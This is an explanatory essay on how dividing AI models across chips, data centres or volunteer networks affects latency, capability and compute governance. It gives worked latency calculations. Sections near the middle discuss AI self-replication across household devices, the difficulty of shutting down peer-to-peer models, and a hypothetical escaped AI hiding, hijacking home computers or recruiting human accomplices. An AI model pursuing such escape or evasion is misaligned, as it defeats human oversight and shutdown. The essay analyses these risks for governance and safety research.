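# Does splitting an AI across many devices make it less capable? Latency, failures and attack surfaces

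## What it means to split an AI, and the argument that splitting weakens it

An AI system such as a chatbot physically consists of a very large file of numbers and the computer chips that do arithmetic with them. Those chips can sit in one building, in several buildings far apart, or in the homes of people who have never met. People disagree about how much capability the system loses when its parts are spread out. One argument is that delays, breakdowns and attackers make a divided AI weaker than the same hardware in one place. Defenders of splitting reply that distributed computing, which uses many separate machines for one job, already copes with these problems. The answer matters to governments because much of the existing and proposed oversight of advanced AI assumes that such AI needs large data centres.

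### How a language model works

A large language model is a file of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. Text enters as a series of tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own parameters and sends the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again. In the basic form of this procedure, a 500-token answer takes 500 runs through the stack, and each run can start only after the previous one has ended.

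Running a finished model like this is called inference. Training comes first and takes longer, because the chips have to find good values for the parameters. They process a batch of text, calculate how to change each parameter to make the right next tokens more likely, apply the changes, and go on to the next batch. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 of these updates. The chips have to complete all the updates, but nobody is waiting for any single one, whereas during inference a user is often waiting for each token.

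Three measures of speed recur in the dispute: latency, bandwidth and throughput. For a laundry that collects by van, latency is the half hour the van takes to reach the laundry, whether it carries one shirt or two hundred. Bandwidth is the number of shirts the van can bring in per hour, and throughput is the number of clean shirts the laundry turns out per hour for all customers together. A bigger van raises the bandwidth and perhaps the throughput, but a customer with one shirt gets it back no sooner. Network engineers measure latency in milliseconds and bandwidth in megabits or gigabits (millions or billions of binary digits) per second.

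### Three ways to divide an AI

Some division is unavoidable, because large models do not fit on one chip. Alexander Long, whose start-up Pluralis Research builds software for training models over the internet, estimates in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that a single layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes up 140 gigabytes, while NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, holds 80. The 405-billion-parameter version would need at least eleven H100s to run.

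Engineers therefore split one model into pieces. In pipeline parallelism, each device holds a block of consecutive layers, and activations cross the network only between blocks. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside every layer, so the devices must exchange results several times per layer. BigScience's *Petals* uses pipeline parallelism on volunteers' machines, where each participant loads a few layers and relies on other participants to run the rest. Zhang and Matta (2025), in *Rethinking Inference Placement for Deep Learning across Edge and Cloud Platforms*, call such pieces dependent submodels because each must wait for the output of the piece before it.

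A second kind of division is used in training. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train at the same time on different data, and the devices then combine what the copies have learned by exchanging proposed changes to the parameters. These changes can be as large as the model itself, and in the standard form of the method the devices exchange them after every batch.

An owner can also give whole copies of the AI separate parts of a task, such as different files of a large program. Only instructions and finished text then have to travel. The start-up Prime Intellect did something similar to train its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes (participating devices or sites) generated worked solutions to problems, and a central group of chips trained the model on them. The nodes had to receive new versions of the model, but they could keep working with a slightly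 outdated one in the meantime.

### Three settings

"Distributed" training once simply meant training on several GPUs, the processors that do most AI arithmetic. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that every leading language model is now trained this way, so the term no longer distinguishes one leading training run from another. Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, and no AI at that scale exists as one model on one chip. The open questions are how far apart the parts can be and who controls them.

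Inside one data centre, the links between machines are short and very fast. Prime Intellect puts their speed at up to 800 gigabits per second. Moving data still takes time, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that this would begin to limit training runs beyond 2 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, about 500 times what Llama 3.1 405B took.

The next step outwards is to use several data centres with one owner, mainly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will draw 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. They say OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained in more than one data centre. NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches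 a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects companies to build bigger single sites first. A single owner can choose identical machines, lease private fibre and trust its own staff.

None of that holds for the computers of strangers on the internet. Epoch AI puts the upload speed of a typical home connection at about 60 megabits per second, which is more than ten thousand times slower than the best links in a data centre. The machines differ from one another, owners switch them off without notice, and nobody vouches for the people running them. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, on GPUs that various contributors supplied on different continents. Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for this setting and use "distributed" when a single owner trains across many sites. Most writers use the two words interchangeably, so a claim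 about "decentralised training" may concern Google's data centres or strangers' home computers.

### The argument that division weakens

Critics usually make the case in pieces. Put together, it has five premises.

1. Division adds communication. Results that one chip would have kept in its own memory must cross a cable. Ege Erdil, speaking as an Epoch AI researcher in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, adds that every connection on the way costs a fixed time for loading and unloading data, and that longer routes have more connections.
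2. Some of this communication lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that cannot overlap and so sets the total time. If layer 41 sits in another city, its chip can do nothing for a given token until the activations from layer 40 arrive. It is as if the laundry's customer would not send the second shirt until the first had come back. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as Erdil notes, so 1,000 kilometres costs some 5 milliseconds each way on any equipment.
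3. The delay lowers capability. In the time available, the system produces fewer tokens or completes fewer training updates, and so it solves fewer problems or learns less.
4. More parts mean more failures. Each added chip, cable or power supply can become a point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops or degrades the whole.
5. More connections and more owners mean more ways to attack. Zhang and Matta consider an eavesdropper who collects activations in transit and reconstructs a user's original data from them. A dishonest owner of a node could also return false results.

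The conclusion is that a divided AI is weaker than an undivided one with the same hardware. Every large model spans many chips, so "undivided" has to mean that the chips are close together and under one control. The comparison is between, for example, a thousand scattered machines and the same thousand in one hall. The conclusion can therefore hold even though a thousand scattered machines can outperform a single one.

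Erdil applied the argument most firmly to strangers' computers, calling the internet too slow and unreliable for training a leading model, and thought several small data centres were more promising. People who want decentralised AI to succeed list much the same obstacles. Prime Intellect names slow links and mixed hardware. Long sets out the sceptics' case, which includes the burden of guarding against bad participants, and then answers it. In its review, Epoch AI lists low bandwidth, unreliable machines of many types, and trust, and considers bandwidth the most serious obstacle. Its example is again DeepSeek-V3. If nodes with 60-megabit connections exchanged full updates after every batch, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

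### The reply

Defenders of splitting accept that figure for the naive method but say that nobody has to use that method. Nodes can send messages less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each copy of a model trains alone for up to 500 steps before the copies combine their changes, with what Epoch AI describes as a small loss in performance. Nodes can also send smaller messages by rounding their numbers coarsely, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. Finally, they can keep training while messages are in transit, as in a later version of DiLoCo that sends one portion of the parameters at a time.

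When the model itself is in pieces, defenders appeal to a scaling relation from work on SWARM, a method for pipeline parallelism over poor connections. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the activations that must cross each cut but quadruples the arithmetic between cuts. Sending data therefore takes up a smaller share of the time as models grow. (The relation concerns bandwidth. A wider model does not shorten the fixed delay of each message.)

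The remedies for bad parts are redundancy and verification. In SWARM, several nodes hold the same layers, so if one disappears, the others take over its work. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer designs, in which no central machine assigns the work. Newcomers fetch what they need from other participants and submit cryptographic proofs of their computations for others to check. When they wrote in 2025, every training network still had some central control.

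Long also drops the condition of equal hardware, arguing that a scattered network may waste much of its capacity and still train the better model if it gathers far more machines. The Bitcoin network drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, by the estimate Long uses, against 240 megawatts for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. These figures measure electricity, and Bitcoin mining involves none of the arithmetic that AI needs, so they show how many machines a network that pays its participants can attract, but little about what it could train. Epoch AI is more cautious. It judges training at the largest scale over the internet to be technically feasible but doubts that decentralised projects will collect enough chips this decade.

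Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, all start-ups in the field, have a commercial interest in the reply. Google DeepMind and Meta have also produced much of the underlying research. Epoch AI says they did so partly to reuse older chips and to tolerate faults in their own systems.

### Why regulators care

Several rules apply to AI models according to how much arithmetic went into training them. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident reporting above 10^26. A treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban training above 10^24 and make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. These thresholds apply wherever the arithmetic happens, but an inspector must first find the hardware. Small sites could be hidden, but Rahman (2026) observes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine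 Compute Governance?* that the largest data centres cannot be, because their electricity use and size give them away.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate what hiding would cost. The simulated developer keeps every site within the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, links the sites by 100-megabit connections with 100 milliseconds of latency, and trains for up to two years. The hardware would cost $1.6 million to pass the treaty's threshold, $31 million to pass the EU's, and $3.8 billion to pass California's. At the EU threshold, that is about three times what the hardware would cost in one place. A well-planned run at a single site could match the $3.8 billion network's model with about a fifth of the arithmetic. The simulator's settings come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the most expensive scenario has over 2,000, and Rahman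 warns that the exact values at that scale are very uncertain.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told *Transformer* that such fears are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a leading model, even across many sites, and governments can track their purchases. *Transformer* notes, however, that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts at problems, needs fewer exchanges between chips and so is easier to spread across sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the reliance on identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It also cites Mueller, who goes further, arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and no easier to control than computing in general. Some developers want this outcome, and *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*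 (2026) presents its method as a direct attack on the bottleneck that regulators depend on.

Inference raises the same problem after training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), many small installations may together do as much computing as one large one while each remains too small to notice. Kryś and colleagues worry most about shutdown, because the authorities would have no obvious place to intervene if a model ran on a true peer-to-peer network. Zhou and Freeman (2026) write in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that an AI that copied itself across cheap household devices might be slow but would have no central point to shut off.

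## When a slower AI is also a less capable one

Premise 3 of the argument is that delay lowers capability. Whether it does depends on what "capability" means. It can mean the quality of an answer with unlimited time, the quality the system reaches by a deadline, the total work done per day, or success against a faster opponent. Splitting a model can leave some of these unchanged and severely reduce others.

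### The same answers, only later

A chip that receives activations from another city does the same arithmetic on them as it would if they had come from the next rack. As long as engineers leave the numbers alone, a split model gives the same answers as an undivided one, and a user with unlimited time loses nothing. (Machines that add up partial results in a different order can get slightly different last decimals. Now and then this tips the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, but there is no reason to expect worse answers on average.)

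Lossy compression is the exception, because rounding the activations too coarsely to save bandwidth makes the answers worse however long the user waits. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of where the damage starts. The researchers rounded the numbers inside a 14-billion-parameter model to make it faster, then tested it on simulated share trading. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 did almost no harm. The model still traded well with a fifth of its layers at 4 bits, but its profit halved at two fifths, and its output was useless from three fifths upwards. Rounding only the activations that cross a cable should do less harm, because the arithmetic inside each machine keeps its full precision.

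Suppose a task takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, each depending on the ones before it. At 100 tokens per second, the model finishes in a little over 8 minutes. At 5 tokens per second, it needs 2 hours and 47 minutes. The higher speed is ordinary for a data centre. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) reports that the fastest commercial service running Llama 3 70B on NVIDIA chips in 2024 gave each user about 150 tokens per second.

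The two systems can still have the same daily output. If the slow system works on 20 such tasks at once, at 5 tokens per second each, it also produces 100 tokens per second in total, and either system completes about 170 tasks a day. But someone with a single urgent task waits longer for the slow system. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one.

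### What a deadline costs

If the user needs the answer in ten minutes, the fast system finishes with time to spare, but by the deadline the slow one has produced only 3,000 tokens, or 6% of the reasoning. The loss depends on how much the missing 47,000 tokens would have improved the answer.

On many problems, the reasoning that a slower AI has no time for would have improved its answer a lot. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning models on small devices, describes the gains in accuracy from longer reasoning as predictable. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a direct test on s1-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The experimenters either cut the reasoning off at a set length or added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, so that it continued. The model did better on reasoning-heavy tests when it reasoned for longer.

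But more thinking does not always improve a model's answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested models that were forced to think for at least a set number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384. Accuracy did not keep rising with the minimum, and large minimums lowered it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models and reached the conclusion in its title. A slow system therefore loses little on questions that mainly require knowing a fact. The decline under forced thinking is weaker evidence about slow systems, because those models were pushed past the point where they would have stopped. Slowness is still a disadvantage on tasks that require long reasoning, such as a proof that takes a model 50,000 tokens to finish.

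A slow system with many machines can also make many complete attempts at a problem and choose among them, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes from extending one line of reasoning. The attempts can run at the same time, so they add almost nothing to the wait, and *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that several parallel lines of reasoning did better than one very long one. But each attempt has to be long enough to reach an answer, so a hundred attempts of 3,000 tokens are useless if the problem takes at least 50,000 to solve.

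Most of this research measures thinking in tokens rather than time. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) say in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* that work on how much thinking to allow has largely ignored latency. The best evidence on time limits comes from video games that keep running while the model reasons.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on three such games. They measured time in tokens, so the game advanced one step each time the model had produced a set number of them. Making the game eight times faster is then equivalent to making the model eight times slower. An agent that always finished its plan before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, and 0.05 when it had 4,000. In the game Snake, it was still reasoning about a position the snake had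 already left, and it steered into a wall. Cutting the reasoning short did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.01 when the experimenters cut it off at the token limit, while a model that does not reason at length scored 0.39.

Better design recovered much of the loss. Wen and colleagues paired the slow planner with a quick model that could read the planner's unfinished notes, and over the same range the pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a model under time pressure. As the time per step shrank from 400 tokens to 50, again a factor of eight, a model with ordinary training lost at least 97% of its reward. The model trained under time pressure lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on an unfamiliar kind. A third model, which acted without reasoning,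 was unaffected by the shorter time limits but scored poorly throughout. Both experiments used simple games, and the models in the second had only 4 billion parameters, so the percentages will not carry over to other work. But the results suggest that much of the harm from slowness comes from using a model without preparing it for delays.

### Tasks that can wait and tasks that cannot

*Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on the speed of decisions, gives examples ranging from slow ones, such as choosing projects at work, to fast ones, such as swerving to avoid an accident. Kang and colleagues list programming, mathematics and product recommendations among the tasks where delay is acceptable. A proof that takes three hours is as valid as one that takes eight minutes, so a slow AI is as capable a mathematician as a fast one unless it is racing someone to the result.

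Slowness matters more in conversation. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3 to 4 tokens per second, so a model running at 5 tokens per second can keep up if it answers straight away. If it first reasons for 2,000 tokens, the other person waits nearly 7 minutes, compared with 20 seconds at 100 tokens per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. On that view, a system needs a certain speed to count as intelligent.

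Steering a vehicle is harder still. A car on a motorway covers 30 metres per second. If each decision takes 20 tokens, the car travels 6 metres per decision at 100 tokens per second and 120 metres at 5. *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction* (2025) points out that a control system can often predict its next observation and prepare a response in advance, which hides some of this delay. This works on an empty road but fails when something unpredicted happens, such as a child running in front of the car.

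When an AI defends a computer network, its time limit depends on the attacker. Suppose the defender needs 50,000 tokens to work out what an intruder is doing, and the intruder needs half an hour to reach the valuable data. The fast defender and the slow one would reach the same correct diagnosis, but the fast one would have more than 20 minutes left to act, while the slow one would finish over two hours after the intruder reached the data.

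Kang and colleagues measured this kind of competition in their trading simulation, where faster agents got better prices. Their 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.2% in a day when it took 1,302 milliseconds per decision and 23.1% when it took 801. But speed hurt a model half the size, which lost 3.3% at 619 milliseconds and 12.9% at 394 because it made poor trades sooner. In the fighting game Street Fighter, a character can act only about every 200 milliseconds, so answering faster brought no benefit. The trading figures come from one day's data on two shares, and the experimenters chose how steeply prices worsened with delay, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Real high-frequency traders decide in microseconds, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026), which is too fast for step-by-step reasoning even on a single machine.

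### How far apart the parts of a fast mind can be

Better equipment can remove some delays, but it cannot make signals travel faster than light. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculated how large a mind can be if a signal must travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.

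A signal can take at most 5 milliseconds each way. The fastest nerves carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so the parts of a biological brain can be at most 0.6 metres apart (120 × 0.005). A sphere of that diameter has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, which is Bostrom's figure. Light in optical fibre travels 1,000 kilometres in the same 5 milliseconds. Bostrom assumes a slightly faster signal and calculates a volume of 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

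A machine as wide as France could therefore have internal delays no longer than those of a brain slightly over half a metre across, so distance alone does not rule out a single, fairly quick mind on that scale. But this comparison covers only one exchange, and a thought may need many. If every token required one 10-millisecond return trip, the model could produce at most 100 tokens per second. With 20 successive return trips per token, the limit would be 5 tokens per second, even if the arithmetic took no time. Brains can work with slow signals because they do many things in parallel and few in sequence. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second takes no more than about a hundred successive steps. A language model must run its layers one after another for every token. The comparison with a brain also leaves out bandwidth, the time equipment takes to handle each message,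 and the extra distance added by indirect cable routes.

Anders Sandberg, who has written on the physics of planet-sized computers, notes that the faster a system processes information, the longer its internal delays will seem from the inside. Current chips already show the effect. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that NVIDIA's A100 chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, the basic operation in each layer. The chip could do more than a thousand small multiplications while a message travels 1,000 kilometres through fibre. A comment on another forum post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, gives the example of electronic markets, where prices change so quickly that trading machines more than a few kilometres apart cannot usefully coordinate.

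### Would faster rivals make a scattered AI harmless?

In *LLMs can be faster*, the essayist Gwern argues that future AIs may differ from people more in speed than in intelligence, since circuits switch far faster than neurons. If so, AIs on good hardware could similarly outpace AIs on bad hardware. An engineer who works on AI chips, commenting on Erdil's forum post, found this reassuring. The engineer estimated that an AI could run about a million times faster than a brain if every connection in its model had a dedicated circuit. The engineer expected governments and companies to own such machines, while an AI that had escaped human control would be running on whatever computers it could find. The defenders' AIs would then track it down before it could respond. Commenters elsewhere on the forum added that home internet connections are too slow to carry a large model's activations, so a network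 of hijacked home computers could hardly run one.

The million-fold advantage is the weakest part of this argument. The engineer calculated that running a model with 175 billion parameters at that speed would take as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s, nearly as many as Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. The engineer conceded that owners would earn more by sharing the silicon among slower systems. Another commenter doubted that a machine of that size could run so fast, because signals would take too long to cross it. The engineer replied that its parts, like those of modern chips, would not need to run in step, but agreed that robots, cameras and laboratory experiments would not speed up along with the AI.

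A smaller speed advantage could still decide a direct contest, as in the network example. But the defenders' AIs must also be good enough, and Kang and colleagues' smaller trading model shows that speed doesn't make up for a lack of ability. Another commenter added that the defending AIs have to exist, have enough freedom to act and actually try to do their job. They also have to understand what the escaped AI is trying to do, because otherwise extra speed would only make them fail more often.

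The argument also depends on the two sides competing on speed. An AI that stayed hidden could spend weeks on a plan and would need to hurry only once someone noticed it. It might also use money or human accomplices to get onto better hardware. One participant expected chips and software to eventually improve so much that a dangerous AI could run on a system too small for anyone to monitor, so it would not need to be spread across many devices.

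## How much delay a split model adds to each answer

The examples so far compared a model running at 100 tokens per second with one running at 5. Splitting a model can slow it far more than that, or barely noticeably, depending mainly on how often its parts must stop and wait for a message. The same model on the same machines can have to wait four times per token or several hundred times.

### The messages behind one token

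Suppose four chips share a model with 80 layers. Under tensor parallelism, each chip holds a quarter of every layer. To process a token, each chip multiplies the activations by its quarter of a layer's parameters and gets a partial result. The chips then add the four partial results together in an exchange called an all-reduce, and every chip needs the total before it can continue. In every layer, the chips perform one all-reduce after the attention step, which relates the token to the earlier text, and another after the feed-forward step, which processes the token by itself.

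Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, counted these exchanges on real chips. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, needed 65 all-reduces per token, two for each layer and one at the input. The count was the same on two chips as on four. By the same rule, an 80-layer model needs 161. Each message is small, about 8 kilobytes in Llama-3.1-8B, but the next calculation can't start until it arrives.

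Under pipeline parallelism, the first chip holds layers 1 to 20, the second holds layers 21 to 40, and so on. Data crosses between chips three times before the last chip picks a token and sends it back to the first chip, which starts on the next token. Each token therefore takes four messages in a row instead of 161 exchanges. But only one chip at a time works on a given user's answer, whereas under tensor parallelism all four work at once.

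So splitting a model does add communication (premise 1), and for a single answer, practically all of it is on the critical path (premise 2).

Before the model can produce the first token, it has to process the user's prompt. It processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the devices exchange a few large messages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token prompt produces at least 8 megabytes of activations at every crossing, which take more than a second to send over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second.

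### Why adding chips eventually slows a model down

To produce a token, a chip has to read every parameter it holds from its memory. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so one with enough memory to hold a 70-billion-parameter model would need 42 milliseconds per token just to read the model's 140 gigabytes. Splitting the model evenly between two chips would halve the reading time, but the chips also have to exchange results, which takes longer with more chips.

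Erdil put both effects into one formula for tensor parallelism:

time per token = L × k × h × 2(√N − 1) + M / (N × B)

L is the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer, h the time for one hop (a message from one chip to its neighbour), N the number of chips, M the size of the model in bytes and B the speed at which a chip reads its memory. The first term is the time for the exchanges, and the second is the reading time, which shrinks as chips are added. The square root appears because, with many chips, it is faster to split each layer's tables of parameters by both rows and columns, so that each exchange involves only about √N chips. If those chips form a ring, adding up the partial results takes √N − 1 hops, and sending the total to every chip in the ring takes another √N − 1.

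With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and hops of 1 microsecond, the formula gives these times:

| Chips | Exchanges (ms) | Reading memory (ms) | Total per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 90 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 156 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 236 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 195 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 102 |

The best number of chips is (M / (B × L × k × h)) raised to the power of two thirds, which comes to 26. Beyond that, each new chip adds more time to the exchanges than it saves in reading, and 256 chips are slower than 8. This happens inside a single data centre with very fast links, and spending more cannot remove the limit, since the formula already ignores cost. Erdil gets almost the same result for Llama 3 70B, with 26 chips and 234 tokens per second. Larger models can use more chips but still run more slowly. For PaLM, a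 Google model with 540 billion parameters, the optimum is 79 chips and 86 tokens per second.

For large models, the formula implies that halving the time per hop raises the top speed by almost 60%, while doubling memory speed raises it by only about 26%. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, because layers run one after another. Making every layer twice as wide adds less time, even though it adds more parameters.

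The formula assumes unlimited bandwidth and short texts, and it ignores whether the model fits in the chips' memory. It counts four exchanges per layer, whereas Xu and colleagues recorded two, because cutting the tables in both directions requires extra exchanges. The 1-microsecond hop leaves out the fixed time needed to start an exchange, listed as 6.8 microseconds in NVIDIA's software. Over 320 exchanges, that would add about 2 milliseconds per token. The formula also leaves out the time chips could save by loading some of the next layer's parameters while they wait. Its top speed is about one and a half times the 150 tokens per second of the fastest commercial service in 2024.

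It also gives a limit on distance. If a hop takes longer than about 131 microseconds, a single chip with enough memory would be faster than any group. Light travels 26 kilometres through fibre in that time, so even with perfect equipment, tensor parallelism can't speed up a model of this size when the chips are farther apart than roughly the width of a large city.

### The same model across the internet

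Now suppose the four chips are at four sites and each message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive. Tensor parallelism needs 320 exchanges of two hops each, so a token takes 12.8 seconds, and the 10 milliseconds of reading are negligible. A 500-token answer would take about an hour and three quarters.

The time per token depends on how the sites exchange their partial results. With two exchanges per layer and all four sites in one ring, a token takes 19 seconds. If every site sends its results directly to the other three, each exchange adds only one 20-millisecond delay, and a token takes 3.2 seconds. No arrangement comes near a usable speed, because each token requires at least 160 delays in sequence.

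The pipeline needs only four messages per token, which take 80 milliseconds to travel. The chips still have to read the whole model, each reading its part in turn, which takes another 42 milliseconds. The total is 0.12 seconds per token, or about 8 tokens per second, so the 500-token answer takes one minute. This is fast enough to read along with but slow for long reasoning. The 50,000-token task from the previous section would take an hour and 41 minutes.

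The same four chips in one hall, using tensor parallelism, would produce 90 tokens per second, which is 11 times faster. The split model takes 111 milliseconds longer per token. About 80 of those milliseconds are spent sending data between the chips. The other 31 are added because distance rules out tensor parallelism, so the chips have to work one after another instead of at the same time.

Better hardware at each site does little to close this gap. If each site had eight chips sharing its layers by tensor parallelism, the computing time would fall from 42 milliseconds to about 6, but the 80 milliseconds of travel would remain. Eight times as many chips would raise the speed only from 8 to under 12 tokens per second. The same 32 chips in one hall would produce about 230. Distance therefore slows a model proportionally more when its hardware is faster.

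Volunteer networks can have longer routes than this example. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Petals, the user's computer passes the activations from one server to the next. Each server then adds a full round trip, so the 80 milliseconds of travel in the example would become 160. Routing the activations this way lets the user's computer keep a copy of what it sent in case a server drops out.

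### Measurements on real machines

Even inside one server, communication can take up much of the time needed to produce an answer. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, ran a 32-billion-parameter model on up to eight A100 chips joined by NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. As more chips shared each layer, communication grew to 30–40% of the time spent producing tokens. The chips used only about a quarter of the links' bandwidth because the messages were so small that starting and coordinating each exchange took longer than moving the data.

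The eight chips were still faster than four, two or one. Communication took a large share of the time because the rest of the work had become quick, so that share doesn't mean splitting was a mistake.

Mirzaei and Mitra also measured pipelines on the same server. Their formula for the share of time the chips are idle is (P − 1) / (W + P − 1), where P is the number of chips in the pipeline and W is the number of requests in progress. With eight chips, this is 88% for one request and 10% for 64. In their tests, the eight-chip pipeline had the longest delay between tokens even though it communicated the least.

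When reading prompts, however, pipelines produced the first token sooner than tensor parallelism for 128 requests of 1,000 tokens each. Tensor parallelism spent nearly 40% of the time to first token on communication. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for a single request on eight chips, where the first token took 70 milliseconds with tensor parallelism and 2,430 milliseconds with a pipeline. The number of requests probably explains the difference, since a single short prompt cannot keep eight pipeline stages busy.

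Xu and colleagues also tested splitting a model across two machines in the same building. A 3-billion-parameter model took 0.86 milliseconds per token on four chips in one machine and 11.56 milliseconds on eight chips in two, about 13 times as long. Erdil's formula predicts a slowdown, but the network probably does not explain one this large. NVIDIA's figures for its communication software imply about 20 microseconds for an exchange of this kind, or a little over 1 millisecond per token, and the measured time was ten times that. An eight-chip pipeline on the same two machines also slowed down, from about 2 to 19 milliseconds per token, although its activations crossed between them only once per token. The experimenters had switched off some of the usual optimisations to get consistent measurements, which may explain part of the result.

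The most detailed breakdown of delay over the internet comes from Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. Before testing their own system, BloomBee, they ran a 30-billion-parameter model with Petals on three gaming GPUs, first in a data centre and then in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Network transfers took up 17.8% of inference time in the data centre and 56.6% across the three states. The same work took about 1.8 times as long across the states, calculated from the times and shares they report.

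Much of that slowdown came from limited bandwidth, not distance. The experiment processed 32 requests together, so each transfer carried 416 kilobytes, which takes about 45 milliseconds just to send over the slower of the two links. A single user's activations would be 1/32 of that size. The data-centre baseline was also modest, because it used a pipeline and software designed for slow networks. A company serving the model in one hall would use tensor parallelism and get much better performance from its chips.

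Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AceSpec*, tested running a model's first layers on a small device at the user's end and the rest on a server with four A100s, over a simulated 100-megabit connection. Across three pairs of models and three sets of tasks, the split ran at 51% to 66% of the speed of the server alone. Both the network and the device's much weaker chip contributed to the slowdown, and the test does not separate their effects.

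### Fewer stops, fuller pipelines and smaller messages

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to use fewer sites. In the earlier example, moving the 32 chips from four sites to two would halve the travel time and raise each user's speed from under 12 to about 22 tokens per second.

Software on a volunteer network can choose which machines to use, but not where they are. In Sun and colleagues' model of such a network, each server adds one return trip plus a fixed time for every layer it runs, so using servers that hold more layers reduces the number of trips. BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter language model in their tests, has 70 layers. If each return trip took 100 milliseconds, travel would add 7 seconds per token with one layer on each of 70 servers, but only 0.1 seconds with all the layers on one server.

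Their method first fills the servers that take the least time per layer, then sends each request along the quickest route. In experiments and simulations, it cut inference times by 60% to 80% compared with the rules that Petals uses. Allowing for more simultaneous requests makes the route longer, because each server has to keep memory free for the stored context of every request in progress, which leaves room for fewer layers.

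BloomBee frees GPU memory by moving that stored context to the computer's ordinary memory. The 30-billion-parameter model then fits on two GPUs instead of three, so data makes one fewer transfer between GPUs. On links limited to 20 megabits per second, total output rose by 22%.

Removing a stop helps everyone, including a user who is alone on the network. The next two remedies mostly help the total.

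Overlapping gives each chip other requests to work on while it waits. In the four-site example, each chip works on a token for 10 milliseconds and then waits 111 milliseconds for the next one. With about a dozen requests spaced around the loop, all four chips would be busy nearly all the time. Together they would complete about 96 passes through the model per second, slightly more than the 90 that the same chips complete under tensor parallelism in one hall. Each user would still receive 8 tokens per second, because the loop would take just as long.

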